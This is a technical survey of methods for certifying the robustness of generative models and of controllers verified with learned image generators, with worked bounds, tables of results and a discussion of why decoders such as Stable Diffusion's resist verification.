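Let g(x) be the exact centre for input x. Suppose a ball of radius R around g(x) contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every input x′ within a distance ε₁ of x. For any such x′, the smallest ball that contains half of the noisy outputs for x′ is centred at g(x′) and has a radius of at most R. The two balls together contain more than 100% of the probability, so they overlap, and their centres are at most 2R apart.

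The algorithm computes R using only samples taken at x. By the rule about shifted normal distributions, a ball that contains more than a fraction Φ(ε₁/σ) of the outputs at x also contains more than half of the outputs at x′, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. If ε₁ equals σ, that fraction is 84%. The algorithm measures how far fresh outputs lie from the chosen centre and sets R to a percentile of those distances slightly above this fraction, to allow for sampling error. Because the centre is only approximate, the certified distance is 3R instead of 2R. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence over the samples, so it is similar in kind to a conformal guarantee.

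Kumar and Goldstein applied this to BigGAN, which generates 128-by-128-pixel images from 128 latent coordinates. They measured output distance with LPIPS, a perceptual metric that compares the features another network extracts from each image. LPIPS satisfies only a weakened triangle inequality, which raises the factor from 3 to 10. Certifying one latent vector took about three minutes on one GPU.

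The certified latent changes had lengths of 0.01 to 0.05. A standard normal vector with 128 coordinates has a length of about 11.3, so even the largest change is less than half a percent of that. The certified output distance grew quickly over this range, although the smoothed images stayed close to the originals.

They also smoothed autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with input changes of up to 1. They used total variation distance for these models, which compares the differences between neighbouring pixels in two images. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves this distance at zero, so the certificate does not limit such a change.

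The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, not to the original network. Suppose a generator with one latent coordinate outputs 0 everywhere except on an interval of width 0.01, where it outputs 1. With noise of standard deviation 1, at most 0.4% of the noisy inputs fall in that interval. The exact smoothed output is therefore provably 0 for every input, while the original output jumps from 0 to 1. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed model, which by default runs the network 10,000 times for each output.

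### Flow models and the exponential bound

A flow model generates an image by moving a point continuously from noise to data. It starts at a random z₀ and follows

dz/dt = v(z, t)

from t = 0 to t = 1, where the velocity field v is a neural network. Flow matching, the usual training method, teaches v the average direction from noise samples to images.

Suppose v has the Lipschitz constant L_t at time t, and two trajectories are a distance D apart. Their velocities differ by at most L_t D, so D can grow no faster than that. Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, then gives

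D(1) ≤ exp(∫₀¹ L_t dt) · D(0).

*How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) includes a short proof for constant L. If the integral is 1, the output moves at most 2.7 times as far as the starting point. This factor rises to 148 if the integral is 5, and to about 22,000 if the integral is 10.

The exponential is the limit of a product of layer constants. Solving the equation in N equal steps is the same as running a network with N layers, each of which adds v/N to its input and has a constant of at most 1 + L/N. The product of these upper bounds approaches e^L as N grows. It is loose for the same reason as before. If a field expands distances during the first half and contracts them equally during the second, returning every point to its start, the true constant is 1 but the bound is still e^L.

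The Lipschitz constant alone cannot give a better bound. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (Kunkel, 2025) gives the example of the field v = λz, which multiplies every distance by exactly e^λ. The field v = −λz has the same Lipschitz constant but divides every distance by e^λ.

Kunkel also studies how steep the ideal velocity field has to be, which depends on the data and on σ_min, the small amount of noise left at the end of the path. For smooth log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, and for certain bounded modifications of a normal distribution, the integral stays below a constant however small σ_min is. For a uniform distribution on an interval, the exponential factor includes 1/σ_min, which is 100 if σ_min is 0.01.

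The uniform case shows how pessimistic the bound can be. The field is steep far from the interval because it pulls trajectories together there, but this contraction raises the Lipschitz constant just as expansion would. A one-sided constant, which measures only how fast trajectories separate, would avoid this. Kunkel notes that the theorem could use one but keeps the ordinary constant for comparison with earlier work.

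Limiting the constant during training has benefits and drawbacks similar to those for VAEs. *Flow Matching with Missing Data* (2026) notes that a smaller constant makes the flow more stable but may leave the network unable to match the ideal field. In an experiment in *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026), a model trained without a limit developed steep local changes while fitting outliers. Spectral normalisation, which limits how far each weight matrix can stretch its input, removed these steep changes. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) explains that a steep field is also harder to simulate because the solver needs smaller time steps.

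The limit on the field's steepness can vary over time, since only its integral matters. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*, found that penalising steepness early in generation did not harm image quality, but that the middle phase needs a fairly steep field. A model could therefore use most of the total permitted steepness in the middle phase.

### Stability in face restoration

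*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a model that restores damaged photographs of faces. For each of two designs, it compares restorations that use the same random noise.

The first design, Flow-from-Y, starts the flow from the damaged photograph plus noise. Changing the photograph shifts the starting point by the same amount, so the restoration changes by at most e^ρ times that amount, where ρ is an upper bound on the field's Lipschitz constant at all times.

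The second design starts from pure noise and feeds the photograph to the velocity field at every step. Let ρ_c be the field's Lipschitz constant with respect to the photograph, and let Δ be the size of the change to the photograph. The two trajectories start at the same point, and the distance D between them grows at a rate of at most ρD + ρ_cΔ. Solving this gives

D(1) ≤ (ρ_c/ρ)(e^ρ − 1)Δ.

Making the field less sensitive to the photograph is therefore not enough, because the flow can amplify even a small initial difference exponentially.

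Their method, LipsFlower, limits the field by using approximate spectral normalisation and other controls on the network's layers, and by penalising, during training, any sampled point where an attack finds that the velocity changes too quickly. Hotegni and colleagues tested it on 3,000 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. The attack changes the photograph by a limited root-mean-square amount, and the gain in the table is the size of the resulting change in the restoration divided by the size of the change in the photograph. FID compares the restored images as a group with real photographs, and lower is better.

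| Model | Mean gain | Largest gain | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-from-Y, ordinary | 0.52 | 1.74 | 37.05 |
| Flow-from-Y, LipsFlower | 0.47 | 1.16 | 40.77 |
| Photograph fed to the field, ordinary | 0.23 | 0.95 | 40.24 |
| Photograph fed to the field, LipsFlower | 0.26 | 0.56 | 57.04 |

With Flow-from-Y, every stability measure improved, and pixel accuracy fell by only 0.31 decibels. In the second design, the largest gain fell by about 40%, but the mean gain rose slightly and pixel accuracy fell by 2.32 decibels.

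Neither version has a certificate. Hotegni and colleagues acknowledge that their controls provide no global Lipschitz guarantee, so there are no proven values of ρ and ρ_c to put into the two formulas. The measured gains are lower bounds on the worst case. The attack ran 20 search steps with two queries each, which is very few for a photograph with 786,432 colour values.

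## Verifying a generator joined to a classifier or controller

The proofs so far are mostly about the generative model itself. A generator can also help verify another network, such as a classifier or a vehicle's controller. It then supplies the test images in place of a camera, which makes it part of the specification.

### A generator in place of the camera

Suppose a controller receives a camera image and returns a steering angle. We want to prove that the angle is acceptable for every image the camera could take from a given position, but no formula describes that set of images. A box around one photograph, in which each pixel can change by up to ε, covers sensor noise but not a shadow or a skid mark. A box wide enough to include the shadow also includes many images that no camera would take.

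A conditional generator G offers a way around this. It takes the vehicle's state s, such as its position and heading, and a short latent vector z that stands for everything else in the scene. Joining the two networks gives a single network with only a handful of inputs, and the specification becomes

C(G(s, z)) is acceptable for every s in S and every z in Z,

where S and Z are small boxes. Any verifier that supports the layers of both networks can work on this problem, and splitting the input boxes is effective because they have so few dimensions. The attribute detectors on latent lines used the same construction, but here one accepts the generator's images and judges the second network.

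### The taxiing aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. The aircraft's state consists of its distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. The network estimates both from the image, and the steering angle is

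φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Katz and colleagues trained a convolutional GAN on 10,000 flight-simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway and reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Most verifiers at the time needed fully connected ReLU networks, so the team then trained a smaller network of this type to imitate the GAN. It has four hidden layers of 256 units and about 230,000 weights. Its inputs are p, θ and two latent coordinates between −1 and 1. The latent coordinates are meant to capture variations such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

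Katz and colleagues found from their first verification results that the generator often produced images with artefacts from points near the edge of the latent square. They therefore limited both coordinates to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the square.

The proof works as follows:

1. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees.
2. For each cell, use zonotopes with branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angle over all its states and the whole latent square.
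3. Use the equations of motion to turn this range of angles into a range of next states. Every cell that overlaps the range is a possible successor.

This gives a finite graph of cells. To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the method marks all cells beyond the runway's edges, then repeatedly marks every cell that has a marked successor until there are no new cells to mark. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway.

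The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway are near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. A second analysis follows the graph forwards from all positions on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. The set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

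Both guarantees allow a different latent vector at every step, so they hold even if the scene changes arbitrarily from one image to the next. Katz and colleagues do not report how long the computation took.

### Errors that build up over time

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, AAAI 2025) gives two reasons why this method's results are loose. One is that the method treats the steering angle as independent of the state within a cell. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line with a heading error θ between 1 and 2 degrees, and the network estimates its state perfectly. The steering angle is then between −0.88 and −0.44 degrees. At this speed, one second of steering changes the heading by about the steering angle, so the new heading error is about 0.56θ, or between 0.56 and 1.12 degrees. Adding the heading and steering intervals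 as if they were independent gives 0.12 to 1.56 degrees, which is more than twice as wide.

Cai and colleagues avoid this by analysing the generator, controller and equations of motion together. For the taxiing aircraft, they use star sets, which preserve the relationship between the state and the angle.

The other problem is rounding the result to whole cells after every step. The remedy is to join several copies of the whole loop into one larger network and round only at the end. The table shows the effect in the taxiing aircraft example. The running times come from an appendix to the preprint *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) and are totals across all the machines used.

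| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Joint analysis, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 |
| Joint analysis, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 |

Going from one step to two multiplied the computation by 77, to an average of about 14 minutes per cell.

Rounding weakens the analysis much more in the second system, an emergency brake that must stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. The cells are 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car in the farthest and slowest cell is at least 59.4 metres away and moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. That is still enough to reach the next cell, so after rounding, the analysis must assume the car could be anywhere in either cell. After 100 such steps, or five seconds,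 it can no longer rule out a collision. The one-step method proved none of the 10,000 cells safe.

The next table gives the results for three steps at a time. A cell counts as unsafe if a simulation from any point in it ends in a collision.

| Images and control rate | Unsafe | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 20 per second | 34.6% | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| Grey, 10 per second | 35.2% | 57.4% | 7.4% |
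| Grey, 5 per second | 36.2% | 60.4% | 3.5% |
| Colour, 10 per second | 35.2% | 57.1% | 7.8% |

Controlling the car less often makes it slightly less safe but much easier to verify, because fewer roundings occur per second. The colour version uses self-attention in both the generator and the controller, and its images have 3,072 values, 24 times as many as the runway images. Analysing it took 3,609 machine-hours, about five months on one machine.

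These proofs cover very little variation in the scene. The generator's four latent coordinates follow a standard normal distribution in training, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each. All four fall within that range about once in 250 million draws, so the analysis comes close to assuming a single image for each distance.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) also reports a conflict between control rate and verification. On the taxiing aircraft, the share of cells that could be verified fell from 90% at one control action per second to 76% at ten and zero at 100. The paper's alternative treats steering as continuous. It replaces the joined network in each cell with a linear function plus an error band, then analyzes the result with standard tools for differential equations. This brought the share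 back up to 84%, but that result is not yet a proof, because the error bands were estimated from samples and two leading verifiers could neither confirm nor refute them for about 80% of the cells.

### World models built for verification

More recent work redesigns the generator. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) train a world model, a network that learns to produce the observations an agent would receive from its environment. Their model has no latent vector, so each state gives exactly one image. They argue that latent coordinates without a physical meaning force the verifier to consider images the camera would never produce.

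The world model's training gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller's action. It identifies these pixels by covering small patches of the image and recording how much the action changes. It also penalises the squared difference between the controller's actions for the generated and real images. This makes sense because the camera influences the vehicle only through those actions, but it tailors the world model to one particular controller.

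On four control tasks, the resulting bounds on how well the system meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conditional GAN. Geng and colleagues also split undecided cells along the state coordinate that most changes the controller's actions. When balancing a pole on a cart, a task with four state coordinates, this reduced the undecided share to 8.2%, from 21.9% when splitting every coordinate.

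A model with one image per state cannot represent changes in lighting or weather. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, bring the latent vector back but give each coordinate a physical meaning, such as the amount of light. A latent box then describes a definite range of conditions. The state passes through transposed convolutions that set the geometry of the scene. The latent coordinates enter only near the end, where they rescale and shift whole channels:

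h becomes (1 + γ(z))h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus constants. The product γ(z)h is the only unusual operation for a verifier, and the standard linear bounds for products handle it. This design suits changes that affect the whole picture. It seems less able to represent a local change, such as a new skid mark in one place.

Training takes less than a minute on one GPU. The model reproduced held-out images more accurately than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

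Akinwande and colleagues also combine several kinds of analysis. They first run simulations to find failures, then use methods that need more computation, such as analysing several steps together or working backwards from a collision, only on the cells that remain. With the original GAN, this settled every cell of the grey braking system, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. With the new world model, it settled more than 80% of the cells in the colour version. Both figures count cells where a simulation found a collision as settled.

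They write that nobody had previously reported verification results for the colour version, but Cai and colleagues had settled 92% of its cells at ten control actions per second. They may have been referring to a different control rate.

### Skipping most of the decoding

In all these systems, the verifier has to track a few numbers through the generator, which turns them into an image, and then through the second network, which reduces the image to a few numbers again. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid most of this work for classifiers. They split the classifier into its early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and its last layers, which turn the features into a decision. After the early layers they attach an encoding head, a small invertible network that maps the features to a latent vector of the same length. They train the head together with a decoder, as in a VAE.

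To verify the classifier on a latent set, the verifier runs the encoding head backwards to get the features, then applies the classifier's last layers. It doesn't use the early layers, and it uses the decoder only to turn a latent counterexample into a picture.

The table compares the two approaches on 100 segments, each between the latent vectors of two face images. The classifier predicts gender from 64 × 64 pixel images, and its prediction should stay the same along each segment.

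| Network in front of the classifier's layers | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| Decoder based on ResNet-18 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Inverted encoding head, 32 latent coordinates | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Inverted encoding head, 392 latent coordinates | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The gain in speed is clear, but the higher number of proofs does not show that the classifier is more robust than it appeared with the decoders, because each row uses a different latent space and the segments therefore contain different images. With the encoding head, some feature vectors on a segment may not correspond to any real image. Hanspal and Lomuscio measure how close the latent vectors of real intermediate images lie to the segment, but do not claim to guarantee that the latent set captures the intended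 change.

Their latent counterexamples did not always work once decoded into images. On the face data, only 34% still fooled the full classifier after decoding. A short gradient search from each of the others found a working counterexample nearby.

The approach is much weaker when all latent coordinates can vary together. With 32 coordinates, the largest box it could verify extended 0.01 in each direction, and verification at that size succeeded for fewer than 10% of the queries.

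Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, also leave the image out of the verification. Their classifier and generator share one encoder, so the verifier can start from the latent vector and follow only the classifier's remaining layers. An auditor writes unit tests, such as requiring a face classifier to be at least 95% accurate while the head is turned by less than a given angle. Unlike Hanspal and Lomuscio, Bharadhwaj and colleagues train the classifier to pass these tests by adding a bound on its worst-case error to the training objective. On ImageNet, this allowed 25% larger changes to the image than training against pixel noise, at the same verified accuracy of 88%.

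### Refining the bounds on sigmoids

When the verifier does go through a decoder, the final sigmoid becomes a problem. The verifier can bound a sigmoid exactly for each pixel at the end of a network, but here a classifier follows it. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) deals with this case. The work is also a chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024).

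Wu and colleagues train a conditional VAE on pairs of original and altered images, such as a photograph with and without fog. For an original image x, the allowed inputs to the classifier are

G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) for every z of length at most δ,

where μ and σ are networks that give the mean and standard deviation of each latent coordinate. The generator ends in one sigmoid per output value, 784 for MNIST digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs.

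The method starts by bounding each sigmoid with one straight line above and one below, because bounding every sigmoid closely from the start would create too many cases. If the verifier finds a counterexample under these loose bounds, the method checks whether its values match the real sigmoids. If they don't, the method tightens the bounds on only some of the mismatched sigmoids and tries again. This strategy is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

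For example, suppose the input of a sigmoid lies between −2 and 2, and the counterexample gives it an output of 0.6 at an input of 0. The true output is 0.5. A bent line through the true point rules this out:

output ≤ 0.5 + 0.19x for x ≤ 0, and output ≤ 0.5 + 0.25x for x ≥ 0.

The left piece joins two points on the curve where it bends upwards, and the right piece is a tangent where the curve bends downwards, so the sigmoid never crosses the line. Wu and colleagues prove that two straight pieces are always enough to exclude a false point.

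The gain was moderate. For one pair of networks on slanted MNIST digits, linear bounds alone certified an average radius of 0.104, and splitting the ReLUs raised it to 0.139. Refining the sigmoids raised it to 0.157 but increased the average time from 8 to 84 seconds. Even a single standard normal coordinate falls within 0.157 of its mean only about 12% of the time, so these proofs cover a small part of each learned shift.

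At a radius of 0.2, the method certified 96 of 100 digits against changes in brightness, 11 against rotation and 4 against slanting. These counts do not directly show which shift is most dangerous, because each shift has its own generator and the same latent distance may produce a slight change in brightness but a large rotation.

A classifier's training also affects how many digits the method can certify. Two classifiers had almost the same accuracy on generated slanted digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at a radius of 0.1 the method certified 37.0% of digits for one and 73.8% for the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that the classifier with fewer certified digits is less robust, though part of the difference could also come from proofs that ran out of time.

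### Generated images and real ones

The main objection to all this work is that the theorem applies to images from the generator rather than images from a real camera. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

A generator that produces images no camera would take can make a proof fail without good reason, which wastes effort but is not dangerous. The dangerous error is missing images that the camera does take, because the proof can then succeed while the real controller fails. A worse generator can therefore make verification easier. For example, Katz and colleagues trained an alternative small generator that produced only views between the centre-line dashes, so a proof with it would not have covered the views in which a dash is visible.

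They noticed the problem by looking at the generated images, then quantified it with recall. For each training image, a verifier searches the latent square for the closest image the generator can produce at the same state. Recall is the share of training images with a match within a chosen distance. The faulty generator had clearly lower recall than the one they used.

Recall measured on training images may overestimate recall on new ones. Testing on new images would give a statistical guarantee. If 10,000 of them all had a match within some distance, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of images from the same source would lack one. The guarantee would not cover images taken while the aircraft taxis at dusk or on another runway, because those come from a different source.

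*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) turns the requirement into an explicit assumption: for every state and every real image, some latent vector gives an image within a distance ε. If this is true, one can close the gap by verifying

C(G(s, z) + e) for every e of length at most ε,

since every real image then has this form. The cost is one additional free variable per pixel, and the proof works only if the controller tolerates noise of that size. The harder problem is that nobody can check the assumption for all real images. If there were a precise description of that set, the generator would not be needed.

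Another reply relies on a theorem by Wong and Kolter about conditional VAEs, which Wu and colleagues cite. If the training loss is low enough over the whole population of images, then with high probability some latent vector within a certain radius closely reproduces a real altered image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. The classifier's proof would also have to cover latent vectors out to that radius, and their average certified radii were all below 0.3.

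They also recommend that people review the counterexamples. If the image looks realistic, the classifier needs work, and if it does not, the generator needs more data. This review can catch unrealistic images but not realistic ones that the generator fails to produce, because a successful proof leaves no counterexample to review. A study by Bharadhwaj and colleagues has the same limit. People could not tell its generated images from real ones over a fairly wide range of latent changes, but the study did not test whether the images covered everything a camera might record.

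If the scene is simple, a visual controller can be verified without a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides the scene into objects, computes how each one moves and turns in the image, and combines the results into linear bounds on every pixel. The experiments use simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole. Cai and colleagues note that geometric camera models do not extend to complex scenes.

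As of late 2026, no published method appears to prove a limit on how much a generator's images differ from a real camera's. A system could instead check each image as it arrives. Bharadhwaj and colleagues encode the new image and test whether the relevant latent coordinate lies in a range based on the verified training examples. But they calculate that range from the averages and standard deviations of the verified intervals, so it can include values that no proof covers. If two training examples have verified intervals of −0.1 to 0.1 and 9.9 to 10.1, the combined range runs from −0.1 to 10.1, and an image with the value 5 would pass the check.

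## Why verification is harder for generative models than for classifiers

The generators that stand in for a vehicle's camera have about five inputs and produce a few thousand pixel values. Image generators in everyday use are far larger. Size explains only part of the difficulty of verifying them, because verifiers already handle some classifiers with more parameters than a typical image decoder.

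### One condition on every pixel

To prove that an MNIST classifier is robust, a verifier must show that nine margins are positive, one for each wrong digit. It can bound each margin separately, and a loose bound on one does not affect the others. An MNIST decoder has 784 outputs, and a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. A limit on squared distance involves every output value, so the overestimates for individual values add up.

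Suppose a latent box can change each pixel value by at most 0.1, but the verifier's bounds allow 0.15. The bound on the squared distance then rises from 7.8 to 17.6 for an MNIST digit, and from 7,864 to 17,695 for the larger image. Raising the threshold in proportion to the number of pixels would keep the ratio of bound to threshold the same, but it would weaken the specification, because the changes that matter are often local. Replacing an object that fills a patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes 7,500 values, so the squared distance is at most 7,500. If the bounds allow a change of 0.1 in every value, the verifier cannot prove a threshold strict enough to rule out every such replacement, because its bound on the squared distance is already 7,864.

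Exact intervals for each pixel would not solve the problem. For example, a decoder might have one latent coordinate that moves a white vertical bar, four pixels wide, across a black square image. Any output differs from the original in at most eight columns, the bar's old position and its new one. But every pixel is white for some position of the bar and black for others, so each pixel's exact interval runs from 0 to 1, and the intervals allow an image that differs from the original in every pixel. Using them overestimates the largest squared distance by a factor of 3.5 for an image 28 pixels wide, and by a factor of 64 for one 512 pixels wide.

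The amount of computation grows too. Backward linear propagation needs a separate calculation for each quantity it bounds, which means nine for the classifier, 1,568 for the upper and lower limits of an MNIST image, and about 1.6 million for those of the larger image.

### The decoder of a latent diffusion model

A latent diffusion model removes noise from a latent vector over many steps, then uses a decoder to turn the result into an image. The decoder in Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, has 49.5 million parameters, and later models such as FLUX.1 use almost the same decoder design. Stable Diffusion's latent vector has 16,384 coordinates, arranged as four channels of 64 by 64. Its decoder doubles the resolution three times and contains 14 residual blocks, 30 group normalisation layers and one attention layer. The activation function, SiLU, multiplies a number by its sigmoid, and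 the decoder evaluates it about 457 million times for one image of 512 by 512 pixels.

| Network | Size | Inputs that vary | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST decoder, semidefinite bounds | about 10,000 values | 8 or 16 | 28 × 28 |
| Face decoder, along a line | 74,128 neurons | 1 | 64 × 64 |
| Road-scene generators in the competition | up to 68 million parameters, including a second network | 5 | up to 64 × 64 |
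| Stable Diffusion's decoder | 49.5 million parameters, 457 million activations | 16,384 | 512 × 512 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe has 138 million parameters, and the best tool settled all 18 of its instances, although some allowed only one pixel to change. A decoder with fewer parameters can still compute far more values, because a convolution uses the same weights at every position. The widest layer of Stable Diffusion's decoder has 67 million values.

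The methods described earlier run into different limits at this size:

- Interval bounds need only two numbers per value, or about 540 megabytes for the widest layer. They would run on an ordinary graphics processor but would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything useful.
- Forward linear bounds store a coefficient for every latent coordinate, which takes about 8.8 terabytes for the same layer.
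- The semidefinite method ends with an exact eigenvalue computation whose running time grows with the cube of the network's size. Extrapolating from the two hours it took for the MNIST decoder gives more than a billion years.
- Halving the range of every latent coordinate once would produce about 10⁴⁹³² boxes.

Much of this difficulty comes from the number of input dimensions that can vary. If only five latent directions vary, forward linear bounds for the widest layer fit in about 3 gigabytes. A verifier could then compute bounds for the whole decoder, but they might be loose.

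### How attention loosens the bounds

An attention layer lets each position in an image draw on information from all the others. It computes three lists of numbers for each position: a query, a key and a value. The score between positions i and j is the sum of the products of the entries of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their number. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K for one position into weights,

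wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

which are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under these weights. In Stable Diffusion's decoder the lists have 512 entries and there are 4,096 positions, which gives 16.8 million weights.

A linear verifier first loses precision on the products, because both factors depend on the input. If each factor can vary by r in either direction, the standard linear lower bound is r² below the true product at the centre of the range. The score is the sum of 512 such products divided by √512, so its error there is 22.6r². With r = 0.5, the bound on the score is 5.7 too low, and the exponential in the softmax turns that into a factor of almost 300. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) warns that linear bounds of this kind may be too loose for real-world models.

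The softmax adds a second problem, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that one weight can rise only if others fall. Suppose all 4,096 values equal 1 and each score lies between −1 and 1. The output is exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight on its own can lie anywhere between 0.000033 and 0.0018, so interval arithmetic places the output between 0.14 and 7.4.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this by minimising the weighted average directly over the intervals of the scores. Raising a position's score moves the average towards that position's value. The average is therefore lowest when positions with values above it have their lowest possible scores and positions with values below it have their highest. After sorting the positions by value, a verifier needs to check only 4,097 combinations. In the example above, this gives a minimum of exactly 1. According to the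 paper, no sound method can do better if it knows only the intervals. But the scores all depend on the same latent vector, and using separate intervals loses that relationship.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) keeps more of the dependence between softmax weights. A polynomial zonotope is a zonotope that also allows products of its free coefficients. The method expresses all the weights in terms of the same coefficients, so subtracting one weight from another preserves the link between them. The paper's claim that the literature had no sound treatment of softmax for sets of inputs seems too strong, since earlier work on transformers had already derived linear and convex bounds for softmax.

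### Normalisation by the current image

Group normalisation divides a layer's channels into groups, 32 of them in Stable Diffusion's decoder. Within each group it replaces every value x by

(x − m) / √(v + ε),

where m and v are the group's mean and variance for the current image and ε is a small constant, here 10⁻⁶. In a full-resolution layer with 128 channels, one group contains more than a million values, and each output depends on all of them.

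Dividing by the standard deviation causes most of the looseness in the bounds. Suppose a group has a standard deviation of 1 and every value in it can change by up to r. The standard deviation can then fall to 1 − r. With r = 0.1, the divisor stays between 0.9 and 1.1, which is harmless. With r = 0.5, it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. With r = 1, the standard deviation can reach zero, and only ε keeps the bound finite, at 1,000 times the numerator. In a decoder with 30 of these normalization layers, the proof fails if the bounds get this wide in even one of them.

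A verifier can tighten loose bounds with facts that hold for any input. The squares of the normalised values in a group average at most 1, so no value can exceed the square root of the group's size. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses constraints of this kind to tighten its bounds for softmax and layer normalisation. The limit is 2.8 for its smallest test network, which normalises eight values at a time, and 28 for GPT-2 small, its largest, which normalises 768. For a group of about a million values, the limit is 1,024, which is too high to help with an image decoder.

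Replacing these layers with batch normalisation makes them linear but requires training a new network. The two vision transformers in the competition that use this replacement classify only 60% and 62% of small colour photographs correctly, though their small size and robust training probably explain much of the low accuracy. The best-scoring tool overall, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of the two networks' 200 properties within the time limit.

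A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, so even an unsound tool could get full marks. On another benchmark, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight instances that have counterexamples.

### Fifty denoising steps

A diffusion sampler applies its denoising network many times before the decoder runs. Stable Diffusion's denoising network has about 860 million parameters and is commonly run for 50 steps. Suppose each step widens the verifier's bounds by a factor of 1.2. After 50 steps, the bounds are wider by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, so an initial uncertainty of ±0.001 becomes ±9.1.

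This can happen even if the sampler really brings nearby points together. Take a simple step that subtracts a fifth of the network's prediction from the current value,

x′ = x − 0.2 f(x), with f(x) = x.

Each step actually multiplies the width by 0.8, because x′ = 0.8x. Interval arithmetic treats x and f(x) as independent and adds their widths, which gives a factor of 1.2. After 50 steps, the true width is 0.000014 of its original size, while the bound has grown 9,100 times. Linear bounds would be exact here because the two occurrences of x cancel. But real denoising networks are not linear, so some looseness remains at each step and widens the input to the next. Even a factor of 1.05 per step compounds to 11.5 over 50 steps.

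Many text-to-image samplers use a technique called guidance, which makes interval bounds looser. They run the network twice at each step, once with the text prompt and once without, and combine the two predictions. A typical setting takes 7.5 times the first minus 6.5 times the second. If both predictions rise and fall together by up to r, the combination also varies by up to r, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 14r.

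Few-step samplers, which use networks trained to generate an image in one to about eight passes, reduce the accumulation. Four steps at a factor of 1.2 each would give 2.1, but each step has to make a larger change, so its factor will probably be higher. A one-step generator that reproduced the 50-step sampler exactly would have the same Lipschitz constant. Using fewer steps can remove the looseness that accumulates between steps, but not the output's real sensitivity. Some few-step samplers also add fresh noise between steps, which for Stable Diffusion adds another 16,384 free inputs each time.

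Published verification is still far from this scale. The diffusion planners of Giacomarra and colleagues used only six steps.

### What training can change

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but the verifier can no longer determine in advance whether certain ReLUs are active. The verifier must then relax or split each of these ReLUs.

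Training can counteract wide bounds by penalising them, but this has a drawback that is well documented for classifiers. Ladner and colleagues list recent results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, and the table shows those for one of the two network sizes tested.

| Allowed change per colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Certified robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

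Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, so certification at the larger radius costs nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy.

There is less evidence for generators. Researchers have trained radio decoders and VAEs for tighter bounds, but these models are all small. Hotegni and colleagues controlled the Lipschitz constant of a much larger face restoration model, but this lowered image quality and did not produce a certificate. As of late 2026, no published work appears to report certified training for a generator the size of Stable Diffusion's decoder.

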